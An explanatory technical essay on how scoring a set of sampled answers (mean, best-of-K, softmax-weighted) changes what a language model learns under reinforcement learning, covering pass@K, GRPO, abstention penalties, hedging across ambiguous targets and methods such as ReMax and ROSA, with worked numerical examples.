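# Best-of-K and softmax-weighted rewards: how scoring a set of samples changes the incentive to hedge and explore

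## Scoring one answer and scoring a set of answers

A language model that answers by random sampling gives different answers to the same question. The usual way to train or test such a model is to score every answer separately and average the scores. The alternative is to draw K answers and give the whole set one score, most often the score of its best answer. Softmax-weighted scoring is in between, giving better answers more weight but still counting the worse ones. The choice of rule changes how much a wrong answer lowers the score, and therefore which answers the model learns to give.

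### Four programs and three ways to score them

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a system by rewarding what it does. A rule that chooses the system's actions is called a policy. As Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, a language model is a policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over answers, and training adjusts that distribution. A plainer word for a policy is "sampler". A candidate is one answer that the sampler draws for a prompt, and a reward is a number that measures how good the candidate is.

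Programming is a convenient example. The prompt describes a function, each candidate is a program meant to implement it, and a computer runs the program on ten tests. The reward can be all-or-nothing (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0) or graded (the share of tests passed). In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model both ways on a set of competition problems. Single-answer accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with the graded reward and fell to 9.2% with the all-or-nothing one. This result comes from one model and one training recipe, but it explains why much of the work on sets of answers uses graded rewards.

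Suppose the sampler writes four programs, A to D, which pass 1, 3, 6 and 10 of the ten tests. An aggregation rule is a function that turns the four rewards into one score for the set. The mean gives each reward a weight of one quarter, and the maximum gives all the weight to the highest. Softmax weights follow the formula

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / [exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ)],

where r_i is the reward of candidate i and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that whoever designs the score has to pick. With τ = 0.5 the four exponentials are 1.22, 1.82, 3.32 and 7.39. They add up to 13.75, so program D gets a weight of 7.39/13.75, or 0.54. The softmax-weighted average is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these weights.

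| Program | Reward | Weight in the mean | Weight in the maximum | Softmax weight, τ = 0.5 | Softmax weight, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Score of the set | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

At a very high temperature, the weights are nearly equal, so the score is close to the mean. As the temperature falls towards zero, the score approaches the maximum.

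The score of one set of four depends partly on luck, so training uses the expected score, the average over all the sets the sampler might draw. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) compare two objectives. Standard training maximises E[r(x, y)], the expected reward of a single answer y to a prompt x. Set-based training maximises E[F(x, y_1, …, y_K)], where F is the value of the set of K answers. If F is the mean reward, the two objectives are equal for any K, because the expected average of K draws from the same distribution is the expected reward of one draw. Scoring a set therefore changes the incentive only when F weights good and bad answers differently.

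When F is the maximum, the expectation is the best-of-K score, also written max@K. If rewards are 0 or 1, this score is also called pass@K, and it is the chance that at least one of K candidates is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary single-answer accuracy. For a sampler that solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent try, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, a sampler with a 10% chance per try has a 34% chance of at least one success in four tries.

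### How rewards change the sampler

In the training loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates answers to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights in small steps. In the programming case, tests provide the scores instead of a reward model. A policy-gradient method sets the direction of each step by finding, for each sampled answer, the small weight change that would make that answer more probable, multiplying the change by the answer's reward, and averaging over the samples. The gradient of the expected reward equals the expectation of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability of drawing answer y to prompt x. This calculation uses the test results but doesn't require knowing how they depend on the text of the program.

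If the reward is used directly as the multiplier, the step raises the probability of all four programs above, including program A, which failed nine tests out of ten, because all their rewards are positive. On average that does no harm, because probabilities must add up to one and the stronger push on programs like D lowers the probability of programs like A. But each training step uses only a few samples, and it raises the probability of whichever programs happen to be among them. Subtracting a reference value, the baseline, from each reward fixes this. The difference is the candidate's advantage, and it replaces the reward as the multiplier. With a baseline of 0.5, the four advantages are −0.4, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.5, so A and B become less likely while C and D become more likely.

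Subtracting a constant from the rewards does not change what the sampler learns on average, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. A constant reward c has an expected value of c under any policy, so the gradient of that expected value is zero and the constant adds nothing to the average step. The same argument works for any baseline that does not depend on the candidate being scored, such as the average reward of the other candidates for the same prompt. Including the candidate in the average, as with the 0.5 above, multiplies every advantage by the same factor (three quarters for a set of four), which makes the average step smaller but does not change its direction.

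Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) builds on this idea. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO removes the critic and instead samples a group of answers for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Programs A to D would get advantages of about −1.18, −0.59, +0.29 and +1.47. DeepSeek later used GRPO at larger scale to train its reasoning model R1 (*OR Else*, 2026).

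GRPO draws a group of answers but rewards each program separately, using the others only as a baseline. Walder and Karkhanis point out that sampling several attempts and rewarding them independently optimises pass@1, however many attempts there are. Training on the best-of-K score requires changing the credit that each candidate receives. Several unbiased estimators of the required gradient exist. In one, which Mahajan and colleagues take from Tang and colleagues, a candidate's advantage is its marginal contribution to the maximum, meaning the best reward in the set minus the best reward among the others. Program D then gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the other three get zero, including program C, which GRPO would have reinforced.

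### A measure, a way of choosing and a training objective

People use "best of K" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Best-of-K scoring measures how often a sampler produces at least one right answer in K tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularized this measure with OpenAI's Codex models and 164 hand-written programming problems. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of them. The second figure shows what the sampler is able to produce, but as Chen and colleagues note, it assumes an oracle that already has the tests and can pick out a program that passes.

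Best-of-K can also be used to choose an answer when the model is in use, by drawing K candidates, ranking them by some score and returning the top one. A programmer who wants an autocomplete suggestion usually has no tests to run, so the ranking has to rely on something else. Chen and colleagues returned the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, which solved 44.5% of problems. This was a gain of 6.8 percentage points over a single sample, compared with the 39.8 points by which a hundred samples had raised the best-of-K measure. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* that best-of-K as a measure and best-of-K as a way of choosing coincide only if the scorer is the true standard of correctness. Usually the scorer is another trained model, which predicts the true reward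 and can be wrong.

Training on best-of-K changes the sampler so that the sets it produces have a high expected maximum. The argument for this is that training for one answer and then drawing many wastes some of the draws. Chow and colleagues argue that a model which will get several attempts at a maths problem may do better to try different strategies than to repeat its best attempt. There was already a hint of this in the Codex experiments, without any retraining. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, with higher values making it more random (it is different from the τ in the softmax weights). For one Codex model, with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

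A related technique, with almost the opposite purpose, trains a model to imitate the best of N answers that it samples itself. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2024 version by Sessa and colleagues. The aim is to make a single answer about as good as the best of N was before training, so the user samples only once and there is no set to score.

### Where the training objective came from

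Training on the best of several samples predates its current popularity. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write small programs in Karel, a teaching language, from a few examples of input and output. Several programs can fit the same examples. The researchers maximised the expected reward of the best program in a "bag" of C programs, rather than the expected reward of one program, and argued that this lets the model get better at "hedging its bets". In their tests, the chance that at least one of the model's top five programs was right rose from 79.3% to 82.1%, while accuracy for the top program alone rose only from 75.7% to 76.2%.

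Koyamada, Parmas, Kozuno and Ishii used the maximum for a different reason in a 2022 preprint. They wanted to explain why a learning system should ever try actions that look inferior, and their answer was that it gets to retry. According to the published successor to that work, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026), their method let an agent in a simulator return to an earlier state and branch off again, and scored the resulting tree of attempts by its best branch.

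Work on large language models followed from late 2024. Chow and colleagues, at Google, described their methods as the first to fine-tune a model for best-of-N selection. That claim is fair for large language models, but the underlying objective is older. In 2025 Tang and colleagues trained on pass@K and majority voting as objectives, Walder and Karkhanis extended the mathematics to graded rewards and to training batches larger than K, and Bagirov and colleagues adapted it to samples from a slightly older version of the model. All of these methods draw the whole set from a single sampler. Mahajan and colleagues instead train K samplers together, each supplying one candidate, because independent draws from one sampler often repeat the same approach. For example, if a sampler spreads its probability evenly over five approaches, five draws will include all five less than 4% of the time.

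### Exploration, hedging and the price of a miss

The 2018 paper is about hedging and the 2022 preprint is about exploration. The two are different, though the same objective can encourage both.

Hedging means choosing candidates so that the set scores acceptably whichever answer turns out to be right. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts records by date but doesn't say whether the newest should come first, and the tests accept only one order. Even a very capable model can't infer that order from the prompt. Including two programs, one for each order, guarantees that the set contains a success. This doesn't require learning anything from the result, and the model will need to hedge again on the next ambiguous prompt.

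Exploration means sampling answers that currently look worse on average, because one of them may prove better. This can happen even when the prompt is clear. Suppose the sampler's habitual method passes six tests out of ten every time, while an unfamiliar algorithm usually passes one but might pass all ten. Trying the unfamiliar algorithm lowers that candidate's expected reward, but if it works, training makes it more common and later answers improve. Nishimori and colleagues stress that exploration only makes sense when there are both retries and uncertainty. With a single try and nothing to follow, the rational choice is whatever looks best now. Taking the maximum over a set also does not make variety valuable in itself. If the rewards are already known, say 0 for one action and 1 for the other, the best policy is to take the good action every time, for any number of tries.

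Hedging and exploring both produce misses, candidates that are wrong or fall short of the target. One of the two sorting programs is bound to fail, and the unfamiliar algorithm usually will. Each failure lowers the mean, but it doesn't affect the maximum as long as another candidate does better, which is why a set containing programs A and D could still get a perfect score. But someone had to run the tests on all four programs, and a user with no tests might have received program A. Bunel and colleagues acknowledged that their own objective assumes one can identify a correct program if the bag holds one. To evaluate a rule that scores a set, one therefore has to ask how a miss affects the sampler's training signal and how much work it leaves for the person who has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

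## What a miss costs under mean and best-of-K scoring

The four programs earned rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. If we replace program A, which earned 0.1, with one that fails every test and earns 0, the mean falls from 0.50 to 0.475, while the maximum stays at 1.0. If the failing program earned −1,000 instead, the mean would fall to about −250 and the maximum would still be 1.0.

### The place a miss takes up

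A miss still hurts under best-of-K scoring because it takes a place that a better candidate could have had. Suppose each draw has a 20% chance of being right. Four draws then include a right answer 59% of the time and three draws 49% of the time, so giving one of four places to a candidate that can't be right lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. With sixteen places, it lowers the chance by less than one point, from 97.2% to 96.5%.

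*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) defines a candidate's "expected improvement" as the amount it adds to the maximum score, averaged over the possible draws of the other K − 1 candidates. Expected improvement can't be negative. A disastrous answer and a nearly perfect one both add nothing when another candidate in the set scores higher than either.

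Under best-of-K scoring, the size of a miss matters only when all K candidates miss, because the set's score is then the reward of the least bad one. At a 20% success rate, this happens in 41% of sets of four and 3% of sets of sixteen.

### Why spread becomes valuable

Let F(r) be the probability that one draw scores r or less. K independent draws all score r or less with probability F(r)^K, and the expected maximum follows from that. For a finite list of possible rewards, Nishimori and colleagues give a closed formula. Sort the rewards from best to worst as r_1, r_2, …, r_n, and let C_j be the chance that one draw earns one of the top j. Then

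E[max] = r_1 − (r_1 − r_2)(1 − C_1)^K − (r_2 − r_3)(1 − C_2)^K − … − (r_(n−1) − r_n)(1 − C_(n−1))^K.

The expected best-of-K score is the highest possible reward minus a sum over the gaps between neighbouring rewards, with each gap multiplied by the chance that all K draws fall below it. With K = 1, this is the mean reward.

A sampler that is equally likely to write program A, B, C or D has a mean score of 0.50 and a best-of-4 score of 1 − 0.4(0.75)^4 − 0.3(0.5)^4 − 0.2(0.25)^4, or about 0.85. Improving program A from 0.1 to 0.3 would add 0.05 to the mean but less than 0.001 to the best-of-4 score, because A's score counts only when all four samples are A.

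The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so the best-of-2 score equals the mean plus half the average distance between two draws. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two samplers. The first averages 6 on single answers and 6 on the best of two, so it has no spread. The second averages 5 on single answers and 7.5 on the best of two. It could be a sampler that scores 10 or 0 with equal chance, because two of its draws would differ by 5 on average, and half of that is the extra 2.5. Best-of-2 scoring favours the second sampler, even though training on the mean would favour the first.

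If rewards follow a bell curve, the expected best-of-K score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. A designer who cares about the best of four should therefore accept a small drop in the mean if the standard deviation rises by the same amount.

Variance in an option's reward helps only if that reward can exceed what the sampler can already get. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with two options. One always gives a reward of 2. The other is a gamble that gives α with probability 1/α and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 1 whatever α is. If both tries in a set choose the gamble, they get the same outcome. Up to α = 2, the gamble is useless despite its growing variance, because its reward never exceeds the certain 2. Beyond that point, the best sampler with two tries picks the gamble with probability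 (α − 2)/(3α − 4), which is 25% for a reward of 4 and 31% for a reward of 10. An entropy bonus, a common way to encourage variety by rewarding randomness itself, gives the gamble the same probability at every α, because only the gamble's mean affects the result.

Rare successes are also hard to measure. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy for the best of K attempts can take about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. A small chance of a large payoff barely changes the mean, but it can determine the best score among K attempts, so the learner has to estimate it more precisely.

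### When every answer counts, abstain below 75%

The two rules differ most when the model may answer "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A guess that is right with probability q has an expected reward of q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.75. With q = 0.2 the expected reward is −2.2, so a sampler that maximises the mean always abstains.

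In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating penalties like this one in the test question itself. They object that plain accuracy penalizes a wrong guess no more than an abstention, so a model scores higher if it guesses whenever it is unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for a general penalty λ as λ/(1 + λ).

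Models trained with such penalties do learn to abstain, though not always where the formula implies they should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a range of penalties. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and scored zero. Training had failed to find the best policy in that case, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20.

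Other researchers have run into the same collapse. *KARL* (2026), which used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, traces it to groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores higher. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), learning to abstain on hard prompts also makes the model abstain more on prompts where answering would score higher, because the same parameters control both decisions.

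GRPO can also cancel out the size of the penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 or 300. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, which explains why earlier attempts to make one model follow different accuracy targets had failed. They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. Their four-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set a target of 10% accuracy and on about 49% when the target was 90%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from roughly 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

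### Abstentions as insurance

Now draw four candidates and score only the best. Let g be the probability that the sampler guesses on any one draw, and let each guess be right independently with probability 0.2. The possible rewards are 1, 0 and −3, and the formula for the expected maximum gives

score = 1 − (1 − 0.2g)^4 − 3(0.8g)^4.

The last term is the chance that all four candidates are wrong guesses, multiplied by the penalty. A single abstention in the set reduces that loss to zero. If the sampler rarely guesses, a wrong guess almost always appears alongside an abstention and isn't penalized, while a right guess gets the full reward. The score therefore rises with g to a peak of about 0.27 near g = 0.49, then falls to about −0.64 for a sampler that always guesses.

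Three guesses and exactly one abstention would do better still, scoring 0.49, because the abstention rules out the −3. A sampler that draws each candidate independently can't guarantee this mix. If it guesses with probability 0.75, it makes three guesses on average, but 32% of its sets contain no abstention, and it scores only 0.09. It has to guess less often to make an abstention likely enough.

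| K | Best probability of guessing | Best-of-K score | Score if it always guesses | Average reward of one answer at the best g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.56 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.64 | −1.08 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.33 | −1.64 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | −1.92 |

As K grows, the sampler that is best for the set gets steadily worse for anyone who receives one answer at random.

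Under best-of-K scoring, a sampler whose guesses are right less than 75% of the time should include some abstentions, for any K. Replacing one guess with an abstention in a set made up entirely of guesses changes the score only if all the other guesses miss. In that case the choice is the same as for a single answer, which is to guess if q is above 0.75 and abstain otherwise. Under the mean, a sampler below this threshold should never guess, but under best-of-K with two or more candidates it should guess sometimes, however small its chance of being right.

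These results assume the guesses are independent, but real models often repeat their mistakes. If the guesses in a set were either all right or all wrong, the best g for four candidates would fall to 0.30 and the score to 0.13. Spreading the guesses over different possible answers would have the opposite effect.

### Aiming close to a cliff

The same tolerance for misses appears when the choice is how far to go rather than whether to answer. In an example from Walder and Karkhanis, the sampler draws a number x from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can only move the centre of the curve, θ. The reward is x² between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so it rises as x approaches 1 and drops to zero just past it.

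With one draw, the best aim is about 0.86, and about 8% of draws go over the edge. With four draws, the best aim is about 0.94, and 27% go over. Moving the aim from 0.86 to 0.94 raises the best-of-4 score by about 0.03 and lowers the average reward by about 0.07. As K grows without limit, the best aim approaches the edge, where half of all draws go over. Walder and Karkhanis describe the policy for larger K as more "risk tolerant". More of its samples overshoot, but at least one is more likely to land just short of the edge.

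### Other ways to seek risk

A risk-neutral decision-maker cares only about the average payoff, while a risk-seeking one will accept a lower average for a chance at a high payoff. Zhang and colleagues call scoring by the mean risk-neutral and scoring by the maximum risk-seeking. Some other risk-seeking objectives don't involve sets of K samples.

In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to write formulas that fit a set of data points. They needed only the best formula the search found, so they maximised the average reward of the top ε fraction of samples and ignored the rest. In the abstention example with ε = 10%, any sampler that guesses more than half the time would get a perfect score of 1 under this objective, because right answers would fill the whole top tenth. Misses below the cut-off do not lower the score, and there is no equivalent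 of the set in which every sample fails.

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an exponential utility, (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], which approaches the mean reward as β approaches zero and the highest possible reward as β grows. In the abstention example, the best policy is to abstain every time when β is below about 1.6 and to guess every time when β is above it. A mixture of the two never scores higher than the better of the two, because the expectation inside the logarithm is linear in the guessing probability.

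Best-of-K scoring favours a mixture of answers and abstentions. It is risk-seeking about individual candidates, because their failures usually don't count. But it is risk-neutral about the set, whose score enters the average at full value even when it is −3, so abstentions are worth including.

### A perfect selector and harmless misses

A best-of-K score describes what a user gets only if the selector is what Jiang and colleagues call "a reliable reward model". In the abstention example, the sampler with g = 0.49 scores 0.27 if the selector can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the selector can only distinguish guesses from abstentions, and returns a random guess whenever there is one, the score is about −2.05. Picking one of the four candidates at random gives −1.08, and ignoring the model gives 0.

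Misses must also do no harm before the selector discards them. A program that fails its tests on an isolated machine does almost no harm, but a message that has already gone out does, and so does a faulty proof that took an expert an afternoon to check. Suppose each wrong guess subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward, whether or not a better candidate replaces it. If guesses are right 20% of the time, c = 0.25 is enough to make always abstaining the best policy again, however many candidates the sampler draws. This value is a quarter of the reward for a right answer and a twelfth of the original penalty.

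## How a sampler should spread its guesses when the right answer is hidden

A sampler that can work out the right answer should give it every time, because the best-of-K score, 1 − (1 − q)^K, is highest when the probability q of a right draw is 1. Even if the tests accept any of three programs, q is the total probability of drawing one of the three, so a sampler that always writes the same accepted program scores as well as one that varies among them. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that best-of-K training with a single known reward always has an optimal policy that gives one fixed answer.

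### Variety that fades when the answer is known

Best-of-K scoring can still keep a sampler varied for a while. If each draw is right with probability q, the slope of the score with respect to q is K(1 − q)^(K−1). With one draw, the slope is always 1. With four draws, it is about 3.9 when q is 0.01 but only 0.004 when q is 0.9, because four draws almost always include the right answer by then. Training at high q therefore pushes only weakly towards q = 1, and wrong answers can keep some probability for a long time.

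Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, studied a sampler that draws a number from a bell curve and receives minus its square as a reward, so the best answer is zero. Ordinary training narrows the curve from the start. With four or eight draws per set, training first widens a narrow curve centred far from zero, because the best of several scattered draws lands closer to the target. It then narrows the curve as the centre approaches zero, and the optimum is still a single point. An entropy bonus changes the optimum, and with the weight they used, the best curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. Nishimori and Parmas see it as an advantage that best-of-K scoring leaves the optimum unchanged, but anyone who wants varied answers from the finished model needs more than best-of-K scoring.

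### Deriving the best spread

Now suppose that the sampler can't tell from the prompt which answer is right, as with the request to sort records by date that doesn't give the order. Let p_i be the probability that answer i is right and q_i the probability that the sampler draws it. If answer i is right, the set contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^K. Averaging over the possible right answers gives

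score = p_1[1 − (1 − q_1)^K] + p_2[1 − (1 − q_2)^K] + …

The q_i add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes another less likely. A small increase in q_i raises the score at the rate K × p_i(1 − q_i)^(K−1). Apart from the factor K, this is the probability that answer i is right and the other K − 1 draws all miss it. If one answer has a higher rate than another, moving some probability to it raises the score. At the optimum, every answer that the sampler uses therefore satisfies

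p_i(1 − q_i)^(K−1) = λ,

with the same constant λ for all of them. An answer whose p_i is below λ gets no probability at all, because even a first small share would add less there than elsewhere.

GX-Chen and colleagues solve this condition for the shares. With n answers in use,

q_i = 1 − (n − 1)p_i^(−1/(K−1)) / [p_1^(−1/(K−1)) + … + p_n^(−1/(K−1))],

where the answers are in order of probability and n is the largest number that leaves every share positive.

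Nishimori and colleagues use an example with two possible answers, which have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 of being right. For K = 2, the condition 0.75(1 − q) = 0.25q gives the likelier answer a sampling probability of q = 0.75. The table adds a case with three possible answers.

| K | Best shares for 0.75 / 0.25 | Score | Best shares for 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.75 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.60 |
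| 2 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.63 / 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.41 / 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.51 / 0.38 / 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.29 | 1.00 |

With two answers and two draws, each answer's best share of the draws equals its probability of being right. With more draws, the best shares become more equal, because the set almost certainly contains the likelier answer already and an extra draw helps more on the other one. In the case with three answers, the least likely one gets no share until K = 4. At K = 3, its probability, 0.1, is just below the threshold λ, 0.103.

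Spreading guesses this way makes any single answer less likely to be right. In the first case, a sampler trained for K = 1 is right 75% of the time, while the best sampler for K = 5 is right on 53% of its individual draws.

Spreading guesses at all matters much more than getting the shares exactly right. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, and the sampler gets four draws. The best shares score 0.858, drawing each answer in proportion to its probability scores 0.847, equal shares score 0.80, and always giving the likeliest answer scores 0.60. A sampler with only a rough idea of the probabilities can therefore get most of the benefit of spreading.

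With two possible answers, two draws could cover both and score 1, but the best independent sampler sometimes draws the same answer twice and scores only 0.81. A sampler that chooses each draw based on the earlier ones can avoid this loss.

### Averaging after taking the maximum

The derivation takes the best reward in the set for each possible target, then averages over the targets. Reversing the order removes the incentive to hedge. If a designer first averages the reward over the two targets in the 0.75 / 0.25 case, the two answers have known rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The best policy is then to give the first answer every time, and drawing more samples cannot raise the score above 0.75.

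Training preserves the incentive to hedge if the grader scores the whole set of samples once for each user and then averages those scores. If the grader instead reports the average satisfaction of many users with each sample, it has already merged their preferences, and taking the maximum over samples afterwards cannot recover the differences between them.

The target also has to stay hidden during training. If the sorting prompt comes up many times and its tests always require the newest record first, the sampler can learn that order, and the target is no longer hidden. The incentive to hedge remains if similar prompts come with different tests, or if the trainer scores each set of samples against several possible targets.

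### A compromise that is never quite right

Some prompts allow an answer that is partly right whatever the target is. Suppose the two sorting orders are equally likely and the reward is the share of tests passed. A program earns 1 if it uses the right order and 0 if it uses the wrong one, while a compromise program passes six of the ten tests either way. Picking an order earns 0.5 on average and the compromise earns 0.6, so a sampler that maximises the mean reward always writes the compromise.

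For best-of-K scoring, let c be the probability of drawing the compromise and split the rest evenly between the two orders. The set loses 0.4 if no draw has the right order, and another 0.6 if every draw has the wrong one. The score is therefore

score = 1 − 0.4[(1 + c)/2]^K − 0.6[(1 − c)/2]^K,

and it is highest when (1 + c)/(1 − c) = 1.5^(1/(K−1)). For two draws, this gives c = 0.2 and a score of 0.76. For four draws, c is about 0.07 and the score is 0.94.

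Like the abstentions in the earlier example, the compromise protects against a set in which every answer fails. This protection adds little here because the worst outcome is 0 rather than a large penalty. Leaving the compromise out lowers the expected best reward by 0.01 with two draws and by less than 0.002 with four. But someone who receives one random answer is worse off with the best sampler for two draws, which averages 0.52 and fails completely 40% of the time. The sampler trained on the mean always earns 0.6.

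Under both rules, the sampler should start drawing the compromise once it is worth more than 0.5. Under the mean, it should then draw nothing else, while under best-of-K the compromise's share of the draws should rise gradually with its value. With best-of-K, a compromise worth 0.9 should get 80% of the draws when K = 2 and 35% when K = 4.

If answers can vary continuously, the best guesses may all be compromises between possible answers. In *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026) look for the best way to draw n independent points when the score depends on the distance from a random target to the nearest point. If the target is on a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions and the error is the squared distance, a single guess should go in the centre. With three or more draws, the best sampler draws from a smaller sphere inside the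 first, so it never hits the target exactly. The smaller sphere has the same centre and a radius of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three draws, 0.8 for nine and 0.98 for 99.

The pull towards the centre gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove that the best radius shrinks to zero if the number of draws grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. So even with eight or sixteen samples, answers near the middle can remain a better choice than specialised ones when the target can differ in many independent ways and near misses earn partial credit.

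### ReMax in bandits and games

Nishimori and colleagues' ReMax objective applies this kind of hedging to a learner whose beliefs change. It scores a policy by the best of K draws, averaged over the values the learner currently thinks each action might have. As the learner finds out more, the probabilities p_i move towards 0 or 1 and the best policy settles on one action.

The researchers first tested ReMax on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The usual measure is regret, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. Each experiment had ten options and 1,000 rounds, and they repeated it 256 times. In every round, the learner computed the best spread for two or three imaginary draws, made one real choice from that spread and updated its beliefs.

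ReMax had about the same regret as two established methods, UCB and Thompson sampling. Weighting the options by a softmax of their estimated average rewards did worse, especially when the rewards followed a bell curve. The similarity to Thompson sampling makes sense, because Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. ReMax with two draws chooses with exactly the same probabilities when one of two options has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0.

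*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) later proved that the method works for bell-curve payoffs and any fixed K of at least two. With A options and T rounds, the expected regret is at most of order √((K − 1)AT log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If no two options have the same average payoff, the long-run regret is at most K − 1 times the lowest achievable, so K = 2 achieves the lowest. A larger K helps a learner that has underestimated the best option, but it did not always reduce total regret in the experiments.

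Games are harder because a player usually can't return to a position and try again. Nishimori and colleagues built RePPO for games, a version of PPO in which the retries are again imaginary. Its critic estimates the return from every available action, and RePPO uses these estimates to calculate each action's expected improvement. The formula accepts fractional numbers of draws, so a designer can choose a value between one and two.

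On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, RePPO worked best with 1.2 to 1.4 draws. It beat both PPO with an entropy bonus and PPO with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. More draws kept the policy more random but lowered the scores. On Craftax, a larger survival game, RePPO with 1.2 draws earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. PPO earned 9.31% without an entropy bonus and up to 11.85% with one, so RePPO's advantage there was not needing the bonus. With 1.4 draws, RePPO earned 10.79%.

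The game results are weaker evidence for hedging than the bandit results. RePPO did not keep an explicit probability distribution over each action's value. It treated the critic's estimates, which shift during training, as if they were samples from one. Nishimori and colleagues write that its behaviour in the games looked more like added randomness than a deliberate search for information. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the slower convergence that best-of-K scoring causes even when the rewards are known.

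### ROSA and the choice of possible rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues apply the same objective to language models under the name ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). The designer supplies several weighted reward functions, each representing one thing the user might want. The sampler draws a set of answers, the trainer finds the highest reward in the set under each function, and the set's score is the weighted average of those rewards.

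GX-Chen and colleagues' central proposition concerns m equally likely reward functions, each of which accepts a single answer that no other function accepts. The only optimal policy then draws the m answers equally often, provided each set has at least two draws. Two draws are enough even with a hundred possible answers. The number of draws affects how quickly training reaches this policy. When there are far more draws than possible answers, the score is nearly flat around the optimum, so they suggest using fewer than 2m draws.

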